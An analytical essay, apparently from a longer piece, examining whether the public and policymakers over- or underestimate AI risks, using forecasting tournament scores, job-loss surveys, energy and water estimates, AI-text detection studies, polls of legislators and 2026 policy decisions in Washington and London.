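For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives an event an 80% chance:

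- If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. A perfectly calibrated person who always says 80% averages 0.16. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, that would have been roughly the middle of the field in the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. (The tournament's own scale doubles these numbers.)

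The Brier score is a poor test of forecasts of very small probabilities. On average, misjudging a probability worsens the score by the square of the error. If the true chance is 3%, a forecast of 0.38% worsens the score by only 0.0007, less than a forecast of 50% does when the true chance is 53%. So the eightfold gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on extinction by AI would barely affect their scores, even if they could be tested on it many times.

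### Thirty-eight settled questions

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT's participants once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Those questions were about AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. On a bell curve, someone that far below the middle beats only about 3 people in 100. But the score measures the size of people's errors, not their direction, so it can't show whether the public was too alarmed or too calm.

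The specialists didn't do very well either. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants. Individually, they didn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. A member of the public who copied out the latest figures would have done at least as well as a typical superforecaster. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

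Pooling forecasts helps the public too. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting skill, the public's median forecast once ranked second, behind the superforecasters', according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd because AI models had overtaken it.

Both groups in the XPT underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard AI tests.

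| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' Brier score on the Olympiad result, treated as a yes-or-no question, would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. A single miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because one burst of unexpectedly fast progress would explain them all.

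Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So the experts weren't simply better informed. They seem to have expected more change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

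### A good record and the year 2100

A critic who needs a benchmark for extinction risk could adopt the 2100 estimate of the people with the best record on short-range forecasts. The institute tested this approach by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing their views on long-range risk. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the critic can't use short-range accuracy to choose among the estimates.

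A weak link could still exist. With at most 169 participants, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so the study would probably have missed one that small. But there is also reason to expect no link, because people mostly scored well on the settled questions by assuming that things would stay as they were, which is a good assumption except in a year when something enormous happens.

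On the AI questions alone, the experts were closer to the truth, and they also gave the higher estimate of extinction. The critic could cite this, but those questions were about what AI would be able to do. Someone could have predicted the Olympiad medal and still think that AI will be safe.

Newer forecasts give a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Three quarters thought that machines able to do every task better than people would have more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030. The forecasts were nearly exact on some tests of AI, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved). But people who expected the machines by 2030 scored about the same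 as those who expected them later.

These forecasters, who were unusually worried about AI, also overestimated how many Americans would share their priorities, at least by one measure. They expected 2% to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did.

### Jobs

Job loss offers a more direct test, because people have beliefs about it and governments keep records of it. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with an average of 25% among workers who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

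Many of them put the chance well below the average. Among those who didn't use AI at work, 53% put it below 5%, compared with 40% among those who did. If a little over a third of workers use AI at work, the median worker's answer was only about 5%.

Hartley and colleagues compared these fears with job postings and layoffs. They found no statistically significant difference between how occupations more and less exposed to AI had done since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They conclude that the data rule out anything close to large-scale displacement, but their range of uncertainty is too wide for that. At its upper end, the share of workers becoming unemployed each month would be 0.37 percentage points higher in an occupation with 10 points more AI use. Over two years, that would be eight or nine extra job losses per 100 workers.

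The overall numbers are better evidence. If a fifth of workers were losing their jobs to AI every two years, about 0.9% would be losing them each month. Only about 1.1% of workers move from a job into unemployment in a month for any reason, so AI would have to cause most of those moves.

None of this shows that the workers are wrong, because the researchers' layoff data end in November 2025, and they asked the whole workforce in March 2026 about the period up to March 2028. They say they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing losses that haven't arrived or misreading their own experience of AI.

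Nobody is sure how many jobs AI has already taken, either. A sociologist who commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers wrote in Fortune (2026) that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which would be nearly four million people if applied to 125 million jobs. Employers blamed AI for 55,000 layoffs in 2025, according to a separate Fortune (2026) report on a survey of finance chiefs. Even if employers had blamed AI for that many layoffs in each of three years, the workers' figure would be more than twenty times as high. Workers may blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and employers may not mention AI when it was the cause. Someone who thinks AI has cost a million Americans their jobs is therefore greatly overestimating the losses if the employers are right, but greatly underestimating them if the workers are.

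Managers have made at least one forecast about jobs whose outcome is known. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce the number of people their organisation employed over the next year. A year later, 14% reported a reduction. McKinsey calls this an overestimate, which it probably is, though a smaller one than it looks. If each of the 32% had thought a cut just 51% likely, the expected share of organisations making cuts from this group would have been about 16% of the total. The overall forecast would then have been well above 14% only if the other 68% also saw some chance of cuts.

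The British public may also overestimate how much AI is replacing workers. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 32% of the public say AI is mainly replacing workers now. Only 15% of employers say so, but they were answering about their own organisations, and managers may prefer to say AI is "assisting" staff.

### Energy and water

People have probably heard more numbers about AI's use of electricity and water than about any of its other harms, and many of those numbers are out of date. The Engineer's *UK public oblivious to AI energy use* reported a study in which only 16% of the public knew about the environmental impact of AI models like ChatGPT. The article used as its benchmark an estimate that a ChatGPT question uses 10 to 30 times as much energy as a web search.

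Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* later put a typical question at 0.3 watt-hours, about a hundred-thousandth of what an average US household uses in a day. Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) explains that older estimates were roughly ten times higher, mostly because they assumed older hardware and less efficient systems. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for its median Gemini question in May 2025 and said the figure had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. The same guess of 3 watt-hours for Gemini would have been far too low in 2024 and twelve times too high in 2025.

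In *From Perception to Action* (2026), 68 of 77 chatbot users misjudged how much energy a question uses, some guessing too high and some too low, although about half had said they were well aware of AI's energy use. The researchers counted 0.30 to 0.40 watt-hours as correct, a range that would exclude Google's measurement. They put a web search at about 0.04 watt-hours, so a chatbot question uses roughly eight to ten times as much. Someone could therefore be right about the ratio but overestimate the amount tenfold, much as smokers could be wrong in opposite directions on different measures.

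Estimates of water use vary even more. A popular claim is that a single prompt uses a bottle of water. Andy Masley, a writer who argues that chatbots' environmental costs are small, told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the researcher behind the figure no longer agrees with it. Sentient Media cites a newer estimate of 6.11 millilitres for writing one email with ChatGPT, or 1.2% of a bottle. By that estimate, anyone who still believes the old figure is about 80 times too high, but it was a researcher's published estimate when they learned it.

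The newer figures aren't settled either. Google reports 0.26 millilitres of water per Gemini prompt, but that leaves out the water used to generate the electricity. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, gives estimates for writing a ten-page report that range from 0.7 litres with one model to as much as 60 litres with another. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, de Vries-Gao (2025) argues that companies disclose too little for anyone to do more than approximate the total. His estimate of AI's carbon emissions in 2025 ranges from 32.6 to 79.7 million tons. A person can greatly overestimate the water used by one prompt and still have no idea of the total.

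### Spotting what a machine made

The benchmark is much firmer when researchers ask people whether a person or an AI made something, because the researchers know the answer. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of this kind. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in all, people did not do clearly better than chance. Text was the hardest to judge, with only 2 of 24 results clearly above 50%.

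People don't seem to know how bad they are at spotting AI-generated text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), participants did little better than guessing when they tried to tell real product reviews from fake ones written by AI. Their confidence was well above their accuracy, and the more confident participants were no more accurate. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Feedback didn't lower people's overall confidence, but it made them confident mainly when they were right.

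This is the clearest error in the public's beliefs about AI, and it implies an underestimate of risk, since people who overrate their ability to spot fakes will underrate their chance of being fooled. Weinstein found similar optimism among smokers, who rated their own risk below the average smoker's. The real risk may be higher still, because participants in a test are looking for fakes, while people scrolling through reviews usually aren't.

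People also misjudge their own use of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared what people said they would use AI for with what they actually used it for. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day it will be two days after Monday. Participants underestimated how much they would use AI for simple tasks and overestimated how much it helps with them.

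The evidence for another apparent underestimate is weaker. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) guessed on average that 31.6% of Americans use AI at least weekly to write or edit messages, while 37.9% of the participants did so themselves. But people who take part in such studies may use AI more than the average American, so the true national share could be below 31.6%, which would make their guess an overestimate.

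### Answers that can't all be right

Researchers can sometimes prove a person's estimates wrong without a benchmark. Suppose a man tells a pollster that human extinction has a 40% chance of happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2100. Extinction by 2050 would also count as extinction by 2100, so the later date can't have the lower probability, and at least one of his answers must be wrong.

His contradiction doesn't show whether he overestimates or underestimates the danger:

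- If the true chances are 1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, both his answers are too high.
- If they are 50% and 70%, both are too low.
- If they are 10% and 30%, his answer for 2050 is too high and his answer for 2100 is too low.

We can conclude only that either his 2050 answer is too high or his 2100 answer is too low, and that his two errors add up to at least 15 points. A pollster could show him both answers and ask which he would change. That would reveal more about what he believes, but not whether he is right.

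Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. Someone who answers 0% for every date is consistent, and so is someone who answers 99%. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction by AI, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. Those answers are consistent because the share is higher for the longer period, but that is no evidence that either is accurate.

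Testing a group this way takes more care. If the same people answer both questions, a median for 2100 below the median for 2050 means at least one of them contradicted themselves. If different people answer each question, chance or a difference between the groups could reverse the order. The college graduates who put extinction by AI at 2% in one format and at 1 in 30 million in another gave clearly inconsistent answers, because sampling error couldn't plausibly produce a gap that large. Their two medians can't both be right, but the medians alone don't show which is closer to the truth.

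Fears of losing a job to AI nearly fail a similar test. Losing a job to AI can't be likelier than losing a job for any reason. Hartley and colleagues note that workers rate the two risks about equally, but the two figures cover different periods. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers gave a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within one year, which comes to about 24% over two years if the risk is the same each year. The two-year figure for AI, 20%, is lower, but it leaves little room for other causes.

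### The same question after a talk

An estimate can also change within an evening. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the Harvard talk in March 2026, and 89 people answered both times. Their median probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Between the polls, they heard Soares speak for about 13 minutes, then a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, followed by questions.

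The rise in the median looks more dramatic than the change in the audience, because 50% and 70% are just the midpoints of neighbouring ranges in the poll. In fact 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down. Those who had heard least about the subject moved the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
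| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

So among newcomers to the subject, polls taken at six o'clock and an hour or so later would have given noticeably different results. Their confidence also rose more than that of the rest of the audience. The experts' fall comes from two people and could easily be chance.

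It is reasonable to change your mind after hearing an argument, but someone who expects a talk to raise their estimate should either raise it beforehand or discount the talk afterwards. If talks like this one reliably raise people's estimates, then either those estimates were too low before or the talks are one-sided, and the poll can't show which.

We can't apply these results to the wider public, because the audience chose to come. People who think it absurd that AI could end humanity probably stayed at home. If they had come, they might have been harder to persuade, or they might have changed their estimates more because they started lower. Some of the 40 people who answered only before the talk may also have left unconvinced.

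Kestin and Soares list self-selection among their study's limitations, along with the possibility that people felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the second poll came right after the event. To find out how easily the public's beliefs change, researchers would have to invite people at random, assign some of them to hear the opposite case, and poll everyone again a few months later.

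## Judge policymakers, whose beliefs are usually inferred from what they do

Amodei complained in January that many US policymakers see nothing to worry about in AI, and Huang complained in July that science fiction was influencing them. A pollster could check both complaints by asking policymakers how likely they think a catastrophe is. Hardly anyone has done so, partly because politicians seldom answer surveys and have good reasons not to state a probability on the record.

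### Asking them

| Who answered | When | Answers | Response | What they were asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislators | Winter 2021–22 | 129 | 2% of those emailed | Choices between statements about AI |
| British MPs | May 2023 | 108 | 17% of the House | Optimism, understanding, regulators |
| Ohio legislators | March 2026 | 40 | 30% of the legislature | Use of AI, who should regulate it |
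| US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | 111 | 32% of those invited | Probabilities |

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed all 7,355 state legislators in their database and asked them to choose between two views: that AI's benefits are tremendous and its social and ethical risks won't be too difficult to address, or that those risks are "a major concern". Of those who replied, 73% chose the second. But neither option fit a legislator who thought the risks were serious but easy to fix, and neither specified a harm or a date. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented among the respondents, who otherwise largely resembled state legislators as a whole. Still, the 2% who replied may care more about AI than the rest.

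The answers also predate ChatGPT. Two surveys of county, municipal and township officials are better suited to measuring change because one came before ChatGPT's release, in spring 2022 (524 responses), and the other a year later (504 responses).

YouGov surveyed British MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. An MP can be optimistic and still give extinction a 5% chance, because optimism also depends on the benefits. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* takes its headline from the same survey, but 6% of 108 MPs is six or seven people, and the figure measures confidence in regulators rather than beliefs about risk. The 2024 election replaced about half the House.

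The Ohio poll is anonymous, which should make the answers more honest. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans wanted federal regulation. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% of Democrats who preferred state regulation were probably one person. In HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% of congressional aides want a mixture of federal and state rules. These are all preferences about who should regulate AI, and someone could hold any of them at any level of worry.

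Only the national security survey asked for probabilities. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, invited 350 people, and 87% of the 111 who answered had worked for the US government, some of them as generals or under secretaries. Of the respondents, 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. That range includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% and one in a billion, so it can't show whether the respondents underestimate the risk.

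The sample is also unrepresentative of officials in general. The organisers recruited through their own networks, and 85% of respondents already worked on AI's risks or opportunities. The Future of Life Institute, which runs a petition to prohibit superintelligence, supported the project.

The most quoted result compares each person's estimated risk of the catastrophe with the highest risk they thought society should accept for the sake of leading in AI. Fischhoff and Slovic put this pair of questions to the League of Women Voters in the 1970s, and it separates belief from values. Of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, 34 (61%) put the risk at or above their own limit. Nine of those 34 picked the same range for both answers, which someone could do with a risk well below their limit, such as 1% against 4%. The other 25 clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit.

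The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, makes a worse mistake. It reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. That figure was the median probability respondents gave, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%.

### Signatures and speeches

Without surveys, observers infer politicians' beliefs from what they sign. More than 100 British parliamentarians support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which says that scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warns that superintelligence would compromise security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The statement gives no probability of extinction, so a parliamentarian could sign because she thinks extinction is likely, because she thinks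 a 1% chance is worth insuring against, or because she wants the regulation for other reasons.

The signatories aren't a representative sample either. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the group briefs parliamentarians and gives citizens tools for contacting them. A signature collected after a briefing has the same weakness as the second poll at Soares's Harvard talk, and the parliamentarians who didn't sign may never have had a briefing.

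Speeches usually leave the harm vague. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an account of a 2026 roundtable in the US House, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy use and its effect on the climate. She is clearly worried about AI, but these concerns don't show what she thinks about extinction.

### "They haven't regulated, so they underestimate the risk"

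Most claims about policymakers' beliefs are inferred from what they do. This inference fails because a policy reflects at least five things: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the measure costs, whether it would work, and what else the policymaker is trying to achieve. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. An MP who votes against a bill might disagree with its supporters about any of these.

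The survey of state legislators shows that this inference can fail. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call AI's risks a major concern (76% and 70%), but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans favoured formal government regulation. Inferring their beliefs from their policies would have greatly exaggerated the partisan difference in concern. In Colorado, some of the most vocal opponents of a 2021 bill on AI in insurance supported a bill restricting facial recognition a year later. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Legislators dropped that requirement, partly because people doubted that this could be checked.

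Policymakers who worry about AI may also do little because they expect somebody else to act or expect their own efforts to fail. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought governments would be slow to restrict AI releases because companies were already holding back dangerous models voluntarily. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11% of respondents thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress. A senator who doubts that one will pass has little reason to spend a year on it, even if AI frightens her.

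An institution's policy can also differ from its members' beliefs. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Among the survey respondents with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, and the median respondent put the chance of AI escaping human control within ten years at 33%. The strategy compares two risks, so its writers could think the risk from imperfect alignment is high and the risk from moving too slowly is higher.

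Even when people act only for themselves, a critic may have measured a different belief from the one that goes with the action. Among the smokers, for example, quitting was linked to beliefs about relative rather than absolute risk.

### What a tenth of the risk is worth

A decision may depend little on the estimate of the risk. Economists such as Viscusi, a leading authority on the subject, value reductions in the risk of death by how much money people accept for taking such risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion.

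Cutting a 0.38% risk of extinction by a tenth lowers it by 0.038 percentage points, which is worth about $1.3 trillion. Cutting a 3% risk by a tenth is worth about $10 trillion. The 10% column below uses the highest benchmark.

| Share of the risk that the measure removes | If the risk is 0.38% | If it is 3% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $1.3 trillion | $10 trillion | $34 trillion |
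| A thousandth | $13 billion | $100 billion | $340 billion |
| A ten-thousandth | $1.3 billion | $10 billion | $34 billion |

Suppose the measure costs $100 billion, including the benefits of AI that it delays. It is worth the money at every estimate in the range if it removes a tenth of the risk, and at none of them if it removes a ten-thousandth. The disagreement between superforecasters and experts would change the answer only if the measure removed between about 0.1% and 0.8% of the risk.

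So a legislator who votes against the measure may agree with the worried experts about the risk but think the measure won't work. A critic who says she underestimates the risk would have to show that she accepts the cost, the value of the lives and the claim that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. Her vote would then imply an estimate below 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' median. A vote for the measure doesn't show that a legislator thinks the risk is high, either. If the measure cost only $1 billion and removed a tenth of the risk, someone who put extinction at 1 in 100,000 should still vote for it.

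There are serious objections to valuing extinction like this:

- **The price comes from small risks.** Removing a tenth of a 3% risk would be worth $30,000 to each American, children included, and many families couldn't pay that. The worker who takes $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death wouldn't take $10 million for certain death, so the larger figures in the table are probably too high.
- **It counts only Americans alive today.** Including everyone else at the same price would multiply the figures by about 24. Whether to count people who would never be born is a matter on which philosophers disagree, and it could swamp everything else.
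- **It ignores timing.** Much of the risk before 2100 lies decades away, when many of the 340 million will have died of other causes. Discounting at 3% a year, a common practice for future costs, would cut the value of preventing a death in 50 years by about three quarters.
- **It multiplies guesses.** Nobody has measured what share of extinction risk any law removes, and that share is at least as uncertain as the risk.

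The third objection would reduce the $1.3 trillion to about $300 billion, which is still more than the measure costs. The last objection is more serious, because the first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 1,000, while the superforecasters' and experts' estimates differ by a factor of eight. Showing a reluctant legislator that the measure works might therefore do more to change her mind than arguing about the risk.

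### Washington: a voluntary test and a compulsory order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that allows AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would dull America's technological edge. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* adds that the May draft allowed 90 days and that both versions rule out compulsory licensing. In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

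A critic could call this complacent. But ten days later the government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. A critic who had seen only the directive might have called the administration alarmist, but its estimate of the danger is unlikely to have changed that much in ten days.

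The two actions make more sense together if the officials were worried about hackers and rival states. The order's criterion for which models to examine is "advanced cyber capabilities", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners. Neither action is evidence about whether anyone in the White House thinks AI could escape control and kill everyone, so comparing this policy with a forecast of extinction would be comparing two different risks.

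The directive is some evidence of what policymakers believed, because the administration dislikes regulation and wants American companies to win. Its decision to take two leading products off the market for nearly three weeks suggests that somebody thought the danger was real. But the administration may have had other motives, since the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

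Observers also disagree about what the policy is. An analysis in Lawfare describes the order and the interventions that followed as a licensing system in practice. Anyone inferring policymakers' beliefs from their actions would have to decide whether the relevant action was the voluntary framework on paper or the compulsion that companies experienced.

### London: a warning without a law

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this wasn't the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Later that month, a minister told the House of Lords that AI's advancing capabilities "bring serious risks" but that existing regulators would continue to supervise most systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*,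 2026).

On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, and that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

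The same estimate of the risk could explain Burnham's decisions in both September and November, though he may have become more worried in between. The companies closest to superintelligence are mostly American and Chinese, so he may have thought that a British ban would remove about a ten-thousandth of the risk and an international agreement far more. He may also have wanted a cause for the G20 or been influenced by the polls.

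Burnham's warning is better evidence than the American order in that it names the harm, but weaker in that a speech requires much less sacrifice than withdrawing a product. "Could be near" is compatible with a probability of 2% or 60%, so nobody can say whether he over- or underestimates the risk. Refusing a trade deal that weakened the compact would be stronger evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but it still wouldn't show what probability he assigns to it.

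A pollster could get closer to MPs' beliefs by asking them anonymously how high they think the risk is by a given date, how much of it a named bill would remove, and what they would give up to pass it. If most opponents of Sobel's bill put the risk at 3% but thought the bill would remove almost none of it, campaigners would be wrong to accuse them of underestimating the danger.
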